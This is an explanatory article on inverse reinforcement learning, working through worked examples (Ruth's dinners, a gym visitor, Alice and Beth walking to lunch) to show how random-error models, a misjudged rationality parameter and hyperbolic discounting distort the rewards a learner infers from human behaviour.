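# Inferring what people want from behaviour when they misperceive distant, vivid and uncertain outcomes

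## How can a reward be inferred from what a person does?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of what they do, such as the routes a driver takes. These methods produce a reward function, which describes numerically how much the person values each situation or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high reward. Economists have worked on the inverse problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they have arrived at very similar mathematics.

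Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how people act on what they want. Most methods assume that people choose the best available option, apart from some random error. But people also err systematically. They see distant outcomes as smaller than they are, overreact to vivid ones, and treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. A method that ignores these errors is liable to attribute their effects to what the person wants.

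### States, actions and the value of a choice

Suppose Ruth leaves her office at six and either goes home to cook or buys a takeaway on the way. Her situation at the office door is a state, and cooking and buying are actions. Her rewards are what the outcomes are worth to her. A home-cooked dinner is worth 1, after subtracting the effort, and the takeaway is worth 3.5. Cooking also changes tomorrow's state, because it leaves her with leftovers for lunch, which are worth 5. The lunch counts for a little less because it is a day away. Each day of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, which here is 0.9.

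The Q-value of an action a in a state s, written Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow if the person chooses well from then on. If the consequences are uncertain, the Q-value is the probability-weighted average of this total. For Ruth, cooking has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the takeaway has a Q-value of 3.5. Her policy is her rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule can be random, such as "cook on 88 evenings in 100".

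An observer sees none of these numbers and has only Ruth's choices and a description of her surroundings (which states exist and where each action leads). The IRL problem is to find the reward function behind the choices. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for exactly optimal behaviour. Later methods mostly relax that assumption, but all of them need a behavioural model, an account of how a reward function produces a policy.

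### Imitating a person and finding out what the person wants

Some users of IRL only want a machine that behaves as the person does. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected twelve weeks of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. From these they learned how much weight the drivers gave to road features such as speed and number of lanes. On trips held back from training, the model's most probable route covered about 79% of the driver's actual route by distance.

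The weights don't need to be correct for that purpose. The method adjusts them until the model's routes contain, on average, the same mix of road features as the drivers' routes. If the drivers' reward is a weighted sum of those features, the model's routes then have the same average reward as the drivers' routes, whatever the drivers' true weights were.

Other users want the reward itself. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there is little record of how Danes behave under a low one. To forecast the effect of a cut, economists estimated what Danes want from a car, then computed what Danes would do under taxes nobody had observed. The estimates implied that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

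An error in the reward does more damage here than in imitation. The imitator can check the model against the kind of behaviour it has to reproduce, whereas the Danish forecast concerns behaviour that had not happened yet. The economists also used the inferred preferences to compute whether people were "better off", so a mistake in those preferences would distort the judgement of the policy as well as the forecast. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the same distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they say that the preferences need not match the demonstrator's intentions when the goal is imitation, but that the match is crucial when the goal is to understand a person.

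### The noisily rational model

If Ruth always took the action with the higher Q-value, she would cook every evening. One takeaway would then have probability zero, and a learner (the program or analyst doing the inference) that assumed perfect choice would have to throw out her true reward function on the strength of it. The usual remedy is to let the probability of an action rise exponentially with its value:

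P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ open to the person. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. When β is zero they choose at random, and as β grows they become nearly certain to choose the best option. This is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational or softmax. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopted it because it fitted their assumptions and was "easy to reason with". *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it as the standard model.

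Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. In their version, the person always takes the option that is best for her at that moment, but how much she likes each option shifts with passing circumstances that the observer cannot see. If those shifts follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the observer sees exponential choice probabilities. In problems with many steps, the economists' Q-values also include the benefit of future shifts, but for a single choice the two versions coincide. So the formula is the same whether Ruth's occasional takeaway is a lapse or what she really fancied that night.

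Inverting the model is easy when there are two options. Divide one probability by the other and the sums cancel, which leaves

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β × (Q(A) − Q(B))

Suppose Ruth cooks on 22 evenings out of 25, or 88%. The log of the odds, 22 to 3, is about 2, so the gap in value between cooking and the takeaway is 2/β. If β is set to 1, the learner recovers the true gap of 5.5 − 3.5 = 2. If β is set to 0.5, the learner infers a gap of 4 from the same evenings, so a wrong β alone can make the inferred gap the wrong size.

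### From one number to a distribution over rewards

Twenty-five evenings are not many, and a gap somewhat above or below 2 could have produced them as well. Ramachandran and Amir handle this with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward) × P(reward)

The last factor is the prior, which is how plausible each reward function was before anyone watched Ruth. The factor before it is the likelihood, which the learner calculates using the noisily rational model. For each candidate reward, the learner computes the Q-values, turns them into choice probabilities and multiplies together the probabilities of all the recorded choices. This multiplication is valid only if the person follows one fixed policy throughout, which Ramachandran and Amir assume.

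With β at 1 and a prior that treats all gaps as equally likely, a gap of 2 is about five times as probable as a gap of 1, nearly three times as probable as a gap of 3, and some 3,500 times as probable as a gap of 0. A prior can also carry information about the rewards. In many problems most states have negligible reward, and for these Ramachandran and Amir suggest priors that pull rewards towards zero.

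Ziebart and colleagues apply the exponential to whole routes instead of single actions. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average mix of road features. They choose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no further preference among routes. In that distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

This difference changes what the learner infers. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The whole-route model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-by-action model, the driver first chooses between two stretches of equal value, so the separate route gets a probability of a half and the other two get a quarter each. If a driver actually uses all three routes equally often, a learner with the action-by-action model sees the shared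 stretch chosen two times in three. It wrongly concludes that the driver prefers the routes along that stretch, by log 2 (about 0.7) divided by β. On the Pittsburgh data the gap in prediction was small (about 79% of distance matched, against 77%), which is a first sign that a behavioural model with small errors about actions can still lead to more serious errors about rewards.

### Why several rewards fit the same behaviour

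Ruth's evenings determine the gap between two Q-values, but not how much dinner and lunch each contribute to it. A dinner worth 5.5 followed by a lunch worth nothing would produce the same choices as a dinner worth 1 followed by a lunch worth 5. If the learner assumes that Ruth chooses perfectly, even more rewards fit her behaviour, because any behaviour is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere.

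Part of this freedom can be described exactly as potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over any course of action, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. Every policy from that start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

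Ruth's two versions of dinner and lunch are related in this way, with Φ equal to 5 for the state of having leftovers and 0 for every other state. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this kind of change and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further knowledge of the environment.

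How much this ambiguity matters depends on where the learner uses the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when a person is noisily rational, the rewards that fit her policy differ only by potential shaping and by one other change, which moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping its average. These rewards all rank policies in the same order as the true reward. But they can mislead the learner in a new setting. On a Friday Ruth's leftovers have to wait three days, so cooking is worth 1 + 0.73 × 5, or about 4.6, under her true reward. Under the reward that gives lunch no value, it is still worth 5.5. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved, for a model closely related to the noisily rational one, that observing a person under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different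 environments, narrows the set of candidate rewards.

### Random error and distortion

All of this supposes that Ruth weighs dinner and lunch at the office door as her reward function and the discount factor say she should. What actually drives her choice is perceived value: what an outcome counts for at that moment, after delay, probability and vividness have acted on it. In the simplest form, perceived value is the reward multiplied by one weight for each:

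perceived value = reward × weight for delay × weight for probability × weight for vividness

The standard model already includes some of this weighting, since a Q-value discounts tomorrow's lunch by 0.9 and averages over uncertain results using their true probabilities. A distortion is a systematic departure from that weighting. Tomorrow's lunch might count for half its worth instead of nine tenths. A small chance of burning the dinner might count for more than its probability warrants, or the smell from the takeaway might make it more attractive as she walks past.

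Random error and distortion affect behaviour differently. If Ruth's β falls from 1 to 0.5, she cooks on 73% of evenings instead of 88%. However careless she becomes, the share never drops below half, so the observer can still see which option she values more. Given enough evenings, a learner that knows β will also correctly estimate how much more she values it.

If β stays at 1 but Ruth counts the lunch at half its value, cooking has a perceived value of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, the same as the takeaway, and she cooks on half of evenings. A learner that assumes the standard discount and is given the true values of both dinners will infer that the lunch is worth about 2.8, when it is worth 5. If the smell also raises the takeaway's perceived value from 3.5 to 5.5, Ruth buys it on 88% of evenings. The learner then infers that the takeaway is better by 2, when cooking is actually better by 2. Observing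 more evenings would only increase its confidence in the wrong answer.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make this point against the assumption of random error with the example of a man who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Suppose he smokes on 19 occasions out of 20. The noisily rational model infers that the reward for smoking is 2.9/β higher than the reward for abstaining, and correctly predicts that he will smoke on 95% of occasions next week. It would pass a test on held-back days, of the kind Ziebart and colleagues ran on their taxi drivers. Yet software that used this reward to do his shopping would keep buying him cigarettes. One can argue about whether the wish or the habit is what he really wants, but how often he smokes does not settle it, and the model does not represent his wish to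 quit.

Evans and colleagues still use Bayes' rule, but they widen the set of candidates. Each candidate combines a reward function with a set of beliefs, a noise level and a strength of discounting, and the learner scores the combination by how well it explains the recorded behaviour. The smoker's week could be explained by a love of cigarettes, or by a man caring more about his health but giving almost no weight to anything years away when he reaches for the packet.

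## What does assuming random error do to the inferred reward?

A simpler approach than that of Evans and colleagues is to keep the noisily rational model and treat every poor choice as random error. The learner then has only one number to adjust, the rationality parameter β. How well this works depends on how a person's errors are distributed across her choices.

### What β measures

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that β corresponds to the reward a person loses, on average, by choosing imperfectly. If a learner knows nothing about the person's errors except the size of that loss, many patterns of choice would fit. Of these, the noisily rational pattern has the greatest entropy, which is the criterion that Ziebart and colleagues used for routes.

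A larger loss always means a smaller β. In Ruth's choice of dinner, where cooking is better by 2, she loses an average of 0.24 per evening if β is 1 and 0.54 if β is 0.5.

### A uniformly wrong β rescales the reward

The learner usually has to assume a value for β, because behaviour reveals only the product of β and the Q-values. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every Q-value by that number too, since a Q-value is a weighted sum of rewards and the best course of action stays the same. Write β for the person's true parameter and β̂ for the one the learner assumes. Then

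β × Q = β̂ × (β/β̂ × Q)

The left side describes the person, and the right side describes someone who behaves identically but has parameter β̂ and rewards β/β̂ times as large. A learner that assumes a β of 2 when the truth is 1 therefore halves every reward, valuing Ruth's home-cooked dinner at 0.5, the takeaway at 1.75 and the lunch at 2.5. Cooking still beats the takeaway, by 2.75 to 1.75, and the lunch is still worth five times as much as the dinner.

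Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with unlimited data will still rank every policy correctly if the person is noisily rational with a different β from the one it assumes. They also proved that any other departure from the noisily rational model can make the ranking wrong.

The size of the reward still matters when the learner has to weigh it against something else. Suppose some software can order Ruth's ingredients, and its programmer sets the cost of doing so at 1.5 on her scale. Cooking is worth 2 more to her than the takeaway, so the order is worthwhile. If the software infers rewards half their true size, it calculates a gain of only 1 and doesn't order the ingredients, so Ruth has the takeaway.

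In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) bound another loss caused by a wrong β. They study rewards that have to work in new environments, and they score a policy by its reward plus a bonus for randomness. Under that score the best policy is noisily rational, so rescaling the reward makes the policy too random or too rigid. For small mismatches, the loss is at most (β/β̂ − 1)² times a constant that depends on the reward and the environments, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

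In Ruth's choice of dinner, a learner that assumes a β of 1 loses 0.002 by this measure if the true β is 0.9, and 0.010 if it is 0.8. Doubling the mismatch roughly quadruples the loss, but both losses are tiny compared with a gap of 2.

### Too high and too low

A learner can compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, but often it isn't free to do so, because a prior favours rewards of a certain size or the researcher has fixed their scale. A wrong β then changes how much each choice counts as evidence.

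Suppose a learner is given that Ruth's two dinners differ in reward by 2 and only has to infer which is better. Ruth prefers cooking, but she is tired this month and her β is 0.5. On the first three evenings she buys two takeaways and cooks once, which would happen about 16% of the time. A learner that assumes the correct β puts the odds that she prefers the takeaway at 2.7 to 1, and a few more evenings will probably correct it. A learner that assumes a β of 5 treats her errors as a preference and puts the odds at 22,000 to 1. With an assumed β of 0.05, the odds are 1.1 to 1, so the evidence has barely changed the learner's estimate. This learner will need ten times the surplus of cooked dinners to become as confident as the one with the correct β.

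Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, give a general version of the first danger. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by d, the learner's model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β̂d) under the true reward, where β̂ is the value of β the learner assumes. For an option worse by 2, this limit is 0.14 when β̂ is 1 and 0.00005 when β̂ is 5. One large mistake can therefore be enough to make the learner reject the true reward.

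They also argue that a low β is safe even when the person never errs, because the true reward then fits best whatever β the learner assumes. Their proof does not establish this, because it leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, which also depends on the reward. With the denominator included, a reward that gives the chosen options a larger advantage over the alternatives will fit perfect choices better than the true one. Their case for erring on the low side therefore rests mainly on their simulations.

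### When reliability varies

People are more careful about some choices than others. Suppose Ruth has a β of 0.5 when she chooses between cooking and a takeaway at the office door, and a β of 2 when she chooses between a walk and a film on Saturday mornings, when she is rested. Cooking is better than the takeaway by 2, and the walk is better than the film by 1, so she cooks on 73% of evenings and walks on 88% of Saturdays. A learner that assumes a β of 1 for both choices infers that cooking is better by 1 and the walk by 2.

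No rescaling turns one pair of numbers into the other. If the software could free up time for only one of these activities, it would choose the walk, even though cooking makes twice as much difference to her. The same problem can occur within a single choice if someone attends to the price and overlooks the journey, since each feature would then need its own β.

Pooling people also distorts relative values. Suppose Ruth, with a β of 1, and a colleague with a β of 0.25 have identical rewards, and the learner mixes their choices together. Overall, they choose the better of two options 65% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 86% of the time when they differ by 4. The learner infers that the second gap is about three times the first, when it is actually four times. If their rewards differ as well, the result may describe neither of them. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate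 rewards to individual raters, makes this objection to pooled ratings of AI output.

A separate β for each person solves only part of the problem, because Ruth's weekday and Saturday choices would still share one β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the same criticism of methods that fix one reliability per rater across all contexts.

### Estimating β

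Behaviour reveals only the product of β and the reward, so measuring β requires some choices for which the reward is already known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as the need for a calibration reward. Ghosal and colleagues obtained one by telling people which reward to pursue.

They used a grid of 100 squares in four colours, where each colour earned a certain reward. They gave every set of four rewards the same length as a vector, so that rescaling the rewards could not compensate for a wrong β. In the simulations, the learner first estimated β from 20 choices made under four known rewards. It then inferred an unknown reward from five choices made under it. The researchers scored the inferred reward by regret, which is 0 if acting on it does as well as acting on the true reward, and 1 if acting on it does no better than acting at random.

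When the simulated people were noisily rational, the average error in the estimated β was about 0.05, and the inferred rewards were nearly as good as those from a learner that knew β. A default β of 1 did much worse with people who were noisier than that value implies. With people who were more reliable, so that the default was too low, regret barely rose, but the numerical error in the rewards did rise. Erring on the low side is therefore sensible for a machine that has to act on the reward, but less so for a researcher who wants to know how much a person cares about something.

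Ghosal and colleagues then gave each simulated person one of three biases. Some were short-sighted and discounted the future too steeply. Others paid too much attention to the most intense moments of a route, and the rest were too optimistic or pessimistic about the chances of good outcomes. Everyone also had random error with a β of 1. The default learner therefore assumed the correct β, but estimating β still gave better results for the first two biases. The estimate counted the biased choices as extra noise, so the learner relied less on them.

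For people who were both short-sighted and drawn to intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the estimated β and 0.05 with a full model of both biases. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the improvement from estimating β is suggestive, and the further improvement from the full model could be due to chance. In a separate test with short-sighted people, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought it closer to the estimated β, and raising it to 5 made it worse.

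Estimating β did not help with optimism. A β estimated under known rewards is useful only if it also suits the unknown one. Ghosal and colleagues checked this by computing the best-fitting β for every candidate reward. It was nearly the same each time for short-sighted people but varied a good deal for optimists. This may be partly because an optimist's errors depend on what she wants. In the simulation, she inflated the probability of an outcome according to its value to her, so changing the reward changed her false beliefs. The short-sighted person kept the same discount factor whatever the colours were worth. With the strongest optimism and pessimism, the noisily rational model could not fit the behaviour well under any of the rewards they tried.

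A stable β did not guarantee accurate inference either. With a discount factor of 0.1, which makes a person care about little beyond the next step, β hardly varied and the noisily rational model fitted the behaviour almost perfectly. But so many rewards explained the behaviour equally well that the learner could not identify the true one, and it did worse than a learner with the correct model of the bias.

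### Demonstrations, comparisons and stops

People can reveal a reward in several ways, some more reliably than others. Ghosal and colleagues considered demonstrations, where a person carries out the task; comparisons, where she picks the better of two routes; and stops, where she halts a robot partway along its route. A learner that can ask for any of these needs β both to decide which to ask for and to interpret the response.

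In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, because the person chooses from every possible route. At low β, a careless person with that many options will often pick one that reveals little about her reward. A comparison can leave out the uninformative options, so it was the better question at low β.

The learner used β both to choose questions and to interpret the answers, and the importance of each use varied between simulations. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, while the default learner assumed 1 for all three. Using the right values to choose the question was particularly important here. In another, the default was 10 and the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the learner overestimated everyone's reliability. In this case, the β it used to interpret the answers mattered more.

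Seven people took part in a study with the same kind of grid. Each received five reward functions and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each function. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations awkward. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding if they pressed nothing. For the comparisons, they had unlimited time and could see how many steps of each route fell on each colour. The researchers estimated β from four of a person's reward functions and tested it on the fifth, which gave 35 trials in all.

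The estimated β gave significantly better results than a default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to perfect. The clearest improvement came when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). However, only seven people supplied all 35 trials. They could also see the rewards on the screen, and the interface made slips of the hand more likely, so the results bear more on clumsiness than on misperceived outcomes.

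### When the person usually chooses the worse option

Suppose that tomorrow's lunch, which should count for 4.5 at the office door, counts for only 1.1. Cooking then has a perceived value of 2.1 against 3.5 for the takeaway, and with a β of 1 Ruth buys the takeaway on 80% of evenings. She passes up the better option four times out of five, and always for the same reason. The noisily rational model requires that

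β × (Q(cook) − Q(takeaway)) = log(0.2/0.8) = −1.4

The true gap is +2, so the learner would infer it correctly only if β were −0.7. For any positive β, the learner concludes that the takeaway is better by 1.4/β, so changing β changes the size of the mistake but not its direction.

This is because Ruth gives up 2 on four evenings out of five, an average loss of 1.6 per evening. Someone who tossed a coin each evening would lose only 1 on average. A coin-tosser has a β of zero and is the most careless person the model can represent. Ruth does worse than that, and random error cannot make anyone do reliably worse than chance.

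Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, if everyone takes every action at least occasionally, the noisily rational model correctly identifies the best actions whenever the person takes the best action most often in every state. A weaker distortion can meet this condition. If the lunch counted for 3.5, Ruth would cook on 73% of evenings, and a learner that assumed a β of 1 would infer a gap of 1, which is half the true gap but still in favour of the right dinner.

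Estimating β does not correct the inference when Ruth orders a takeaway on 80% of evenings. If the learner calibrates on these dinners, already knowing that cooking is better, the best non-negative β is zero. It then predicts a takeaway on half of evenings and can learn nothing from Ruth's choices. If it calibrates on a mixture of choices, most of them sensible, it might estimate β at 0.1. This low value delays the wrong conclusion but does not prevent it. After 25 evenings with 20 takeaways, the learner would put the odds at 20 to 1 that the takeaway is better by 2 rather than worse by 2. After 100 evenings at the same rate, the odds would be about 160,000 to 1.

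Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, illustrate the same error with a simulated person who walks to a nearby reward because she can foresee only a few steps and a better reward is farther away. Under the noisily rational model, her choice implies that the nearby reward cannot be much worse than the distant one. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), Horter, Markham and colleagues simulated raters who preferred a biased answer three times in four. Language models trained on those ratings were right about 1.7% of the time at every fixed β the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 1. Accuracy was 67.6% when a second language model identified the suspect ratings and the learner lowered β only for those.

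Another possibility is to let β go negative. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a measure of reliability that varies with context and can fall below zero, which means people tend to pick the worse option. A β of −0.7 would fit Ruth's dinners, but +0.7 fits them equally well if the takeaway is the better dinner, so the learner can't infer the sign from the dinners alone. It needs some other reason to think that Ruth undervalues tomorrow's lunch, and if it has one, it is already modelling the distortion.

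## What happens to the inferred reward when people discount the future?

If Ruth may be undervaluing tomorrow's lunch, a learner has to estimate by how much, and also how much weight she gives to a lunch in three days or a holiday next month. A discount function, d(t), gives the weight of a reward at each delay t. Most IRL methods assume that this function has one particular shape, and people's choices often don't fit it.

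### Exponential, hyperbolic and present-biased discounting

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward by the same factor for every step of delay, like the 0.9 per day in Ruth's Q-values:

d(t) = γᵗ

Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly:

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

A larger k means more impatience. When k is 1, a lunch tomorrow counts for half its worth, a lunch in three days for a quarter, and a lunch in thirty days for 1/31.

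Present-biased discounting, which economists call quasi-hyperbolic, puts the whole difference between now and the first step. Every delayed reward loses a fixed fraction of its value, and after that the discounting is exponential:

d(0) = 1, and d(t) = cγᵗ for t of 1 or more, with c below 1

Evans and colleagues illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow. With k at 1, the $110 counts for only 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments come thirty days later, the $100 counts for 100/31, or 3.23, and the $110 for 110/32, or 3.44, so she prefers to wait for the larger sum. But on the thirtieth day, when the $100 is available at once, she changes her mind and takes it.

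Someone who discounts exponentially never reverses her preference like this, because the later payment is worth 1.1γ times the earlier one to her, however far off the pair is. If γ is 0.9, she takes the $100 in both cases, and if γ is 0.95, she waits in both. Present bias does produce the reversal. If c is 0.6 and γ is 0.99, tomorrow's $110 is worth about $65 to a present-biased person, so she takes the $100 today. When both payments are in the future, c reduces them equally and she chooses the $110.

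Reversals of this kind are the main reason for thinking that people don't discount exponentially. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) explain that people typically take a smaller reward today over a larger one tomorrow, but are more willing to wait the extra day when the choice is between rewards 365 and 366 days away. They conclude from the experimental literature that a hyperbolic curve often describes human behaviour better than an exponential one.

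### Reading impatience as a lack of interest

Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, never errs at random, and takes a reward x now over a reward y in five steps. Her choice shows only that y/6 is less than x, so y could be almost six times x. A learner that assumes exponential discounting with γ = 0.99 gives y a weight of 0.95, so it infers that y is at most about 1.05x.

The problem remains when the person's choices include random error. Suppose x is worth 3, y is worth 12 and β is 1. When y is five steps away, the person perceives its value as 2, and so takes x 73% of the time. A learner that knows the value of x and has the right β infers that y is worth 2.1. It understates y by a factor of nearly six and ranks it below x.

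The learner can underestimate rewards at short delays and overestimate them at long ones. Suppose Ruth discounts hyperbolically with k at 1, but the learner assumes she discounts exponentially with γ at 0.9. The lunch, worth 5, again appears to be worth 2.8 when it is a day away, and only 1.7 when it is three days away. The exponential weight falls by 10% a day, while the hyperbolic weight falls more and more slowly, and the two are equal after about 34 days. Beyond that point the learner overestimates rewards, so a holiday worth 100 that is forty days away appears to be worth 165.

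No single γ fits every delay either. A value of 0.70 gives the correct weight at five days, but at thirty days it gives a weight about 1,500 times too small.

### Plans that the person later abandons

If a person's preferences reverse, her behaviour also depends on whether she expects the reversal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a visit to a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. The visitor can go home before or after buying the membership, for a reward of 0. Each action takes one step, and she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

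At the front desk, she values the full plan of buying, exercising and enjoying the benefits at

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

This is better than going home. Once she has paid, the exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so carrying on is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

At this point going home is better. What she does next depends on what kind of planner she is.

A resolute planner keeps to the preferences she had at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive planner makes the same plan at the desk and assumes she will follow it, but she reconsiders at every step, so she buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated planner foresees that she would go home after paying and lose 1 for nothing, so she goes home straight away. Without discounting, the rewards add up to 13 for the resolute planner, −1 for the naive one and 0 for the sophisticated one.

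All three women have the same reward function and the same discount function, but a learner that assumes perfect choice and exponential discounting would draw very different conclusions about them. It would conclude that the naive planner doesn't exercise because she finds exercise more unpleasant than its benefits are worth. Since she bought a membership anyway, it would also infer that her reward for paying the fee is at least 0, meaning that she doesn't find paying it unpleasant. This follows for any γ. The sophisticated planner's behaviour would look the same as that of someone who hates the gym. The true rewards would fit only the resolute planner's behaviour, and only if γ was high enough.

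Sophisticated planners will also pay to remove their own options, which exponential discounters would never do. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) gives the example of hiring a personal trainer to force oneself out of bed at six in the morning. At the front desk, the sophisticated visitor would pay up to 1 for an arrangement that made her exercise. A learner that assumes exponential discounting would have to treat her giving up money and a free choice as an error or as a liking for trainers.

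Resolute planners pose a different problem, because their choice in a given state can depend on how long ago they made the plan. Skalse and Abate give an example in which a person can take a reward of 2 at once or a reward of 3 one step later. If she starts at this choice, she takes the 2, because the 3 counts for only 1.5. If she plans two steps in advance, the rewards count for 2/3 and 3/4, so she plans to take the 3 and later does. Anyone who pooled her choices would find her inconsistent. Ramachandran and Amir's method, which assumes one fixed policy, would also fail unless the learner kept track of when each plan began.

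The three kinds of planner behave identically under exponential discounting, so a learner that makes this usual assumption does not need to determine which kind it is observing. Exponential discounting is also the only form of discounting that guarantees that a person's ranking of plans won't change merely because time passes.

### Inferring a preference from a walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues built a learner that does ask. Their model of the person is noisily rational, with one extra quantity, d, which is the delay from the moment of choice:

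P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

The person's perceived value for an action, EU, is the hyperbolically discounted reward at that step plus the perceived value of the action she expects to take next. Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action she expects to take there. Whenever she actually acts, d is 0.

The naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict a′, the next action. The naive planner draws it from P(a′ | s′, d + 1), as though she will still discount rewards from today's distance when she reaches s′. The sophisticated planner draws it from P(a′ | s′, 0), which is how she will choose when she gets there. If two rewards are five and six steps away, the naive planner expects to keep weighting them by 1/6 and 1/7, while the sophisticated planner knows that the weights will be 1 and 1/2 when she reaches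 the nearer one.

A small grid of streets has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café, but turns off just before it and eats at one of the donut shops. This makes little sense whichever food she prefers. If she wanted the café, she should have kept going, and if she wanted a donut, the other branch was closer to where she started.

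A naive planner could end up there, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a donut is worth 4 and a meal at the café is worth 7.5. The first donut shop is four steps from the start, the second is five and the café is six, and k is 1. At the start, the café counts for 7.5/7, or 1.07, and the nearer donut counts for 0.8, so Alice heads for the café. At the door of the second donut shop, the donut counts for its full 4 and the café, now one step away, counts for 3.75, so she goes in for a donut.

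Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, meaning that she foresees what would happen on that street. She therefore takes a longer route to the café. If the detour takes eight steps, the café counts for 7.5/9, or 0.83, which is still slightly better than the nearer donut. If there were no detour, she would go straight to the first donut shop, unless the café was worth so much to her that she knew she could resist.

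From Alice's walk, the learner infers that she is either naive or extremely erratic. If she is naive, she must value the café enough more than a donut to set off for it, but not enough to walk past the second shop. With the numbers above, the café has to be worth between 5.6 and 8. Beth's detour requires a value between 7.2 and 8. The learner thus infers how strong each preference is as well as its direction, assuming it knows k. When k is also unknown, a higher value for the café combined with a stronger discount could explain the same behaviour.

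Evans and colleagues gave each restaurant two rewards, one on arrival and another a step later, so that the model could represent food that is tempting now but regretted soon afterwards. They also let people in the model be wrong about the world. Each person assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as she observes things, and uses them to average her perceived values.

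If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have been heading there in the false belief that it was open, and settled for the café when she found it shut. The learner considers this explanation for her detour alongside temptation and random error. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she probably believed the shop was open, but reveals nothing about noodles if she knew it was closed.

The clearest departure from the standard model came when the learner was given three choices by one person. She ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's detour. The learner inferred a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that she prefers the café. A learner whose model omits hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as random error, so its predictions about her next lunch are vague.

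A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it depends on the prior. The prior gave equal probability to every value within a fixed range for the noise, the discounting and the rewards. When Evans and colleagues changed the prior to make high noise less likely, the probability rose, because random error was the main competing explanation.

### Comparing the learner with human judges

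Alice and Beth are fictional, so Evans and colleagues could not check these inferences against true preferences. Instead, they asked people to interpret the same walks.

In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew which restaurants were open, and saw two earlier outings that suggested she preferred the café. They then rated four explanations for a new walk on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. The alternatives included a wish for variety, a liking for long walks and a simple preference for donuts.

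The second experiment left out this background information. In it, 31 judges wrote their own explanations for a version of Alice's walk, and 40 did so for a version of Beth's. Most thought of beliefs and tastes before temptation. Alice might not have known that the nearer donut shop was open, or she might have preferred the other branch. The learner's three most plausible explanations matched the judges' in each case. The learner also ranked temptation below false beliefs and ordinary preferences, because temptation produces these routes only when the rewards fall within a narrow range.

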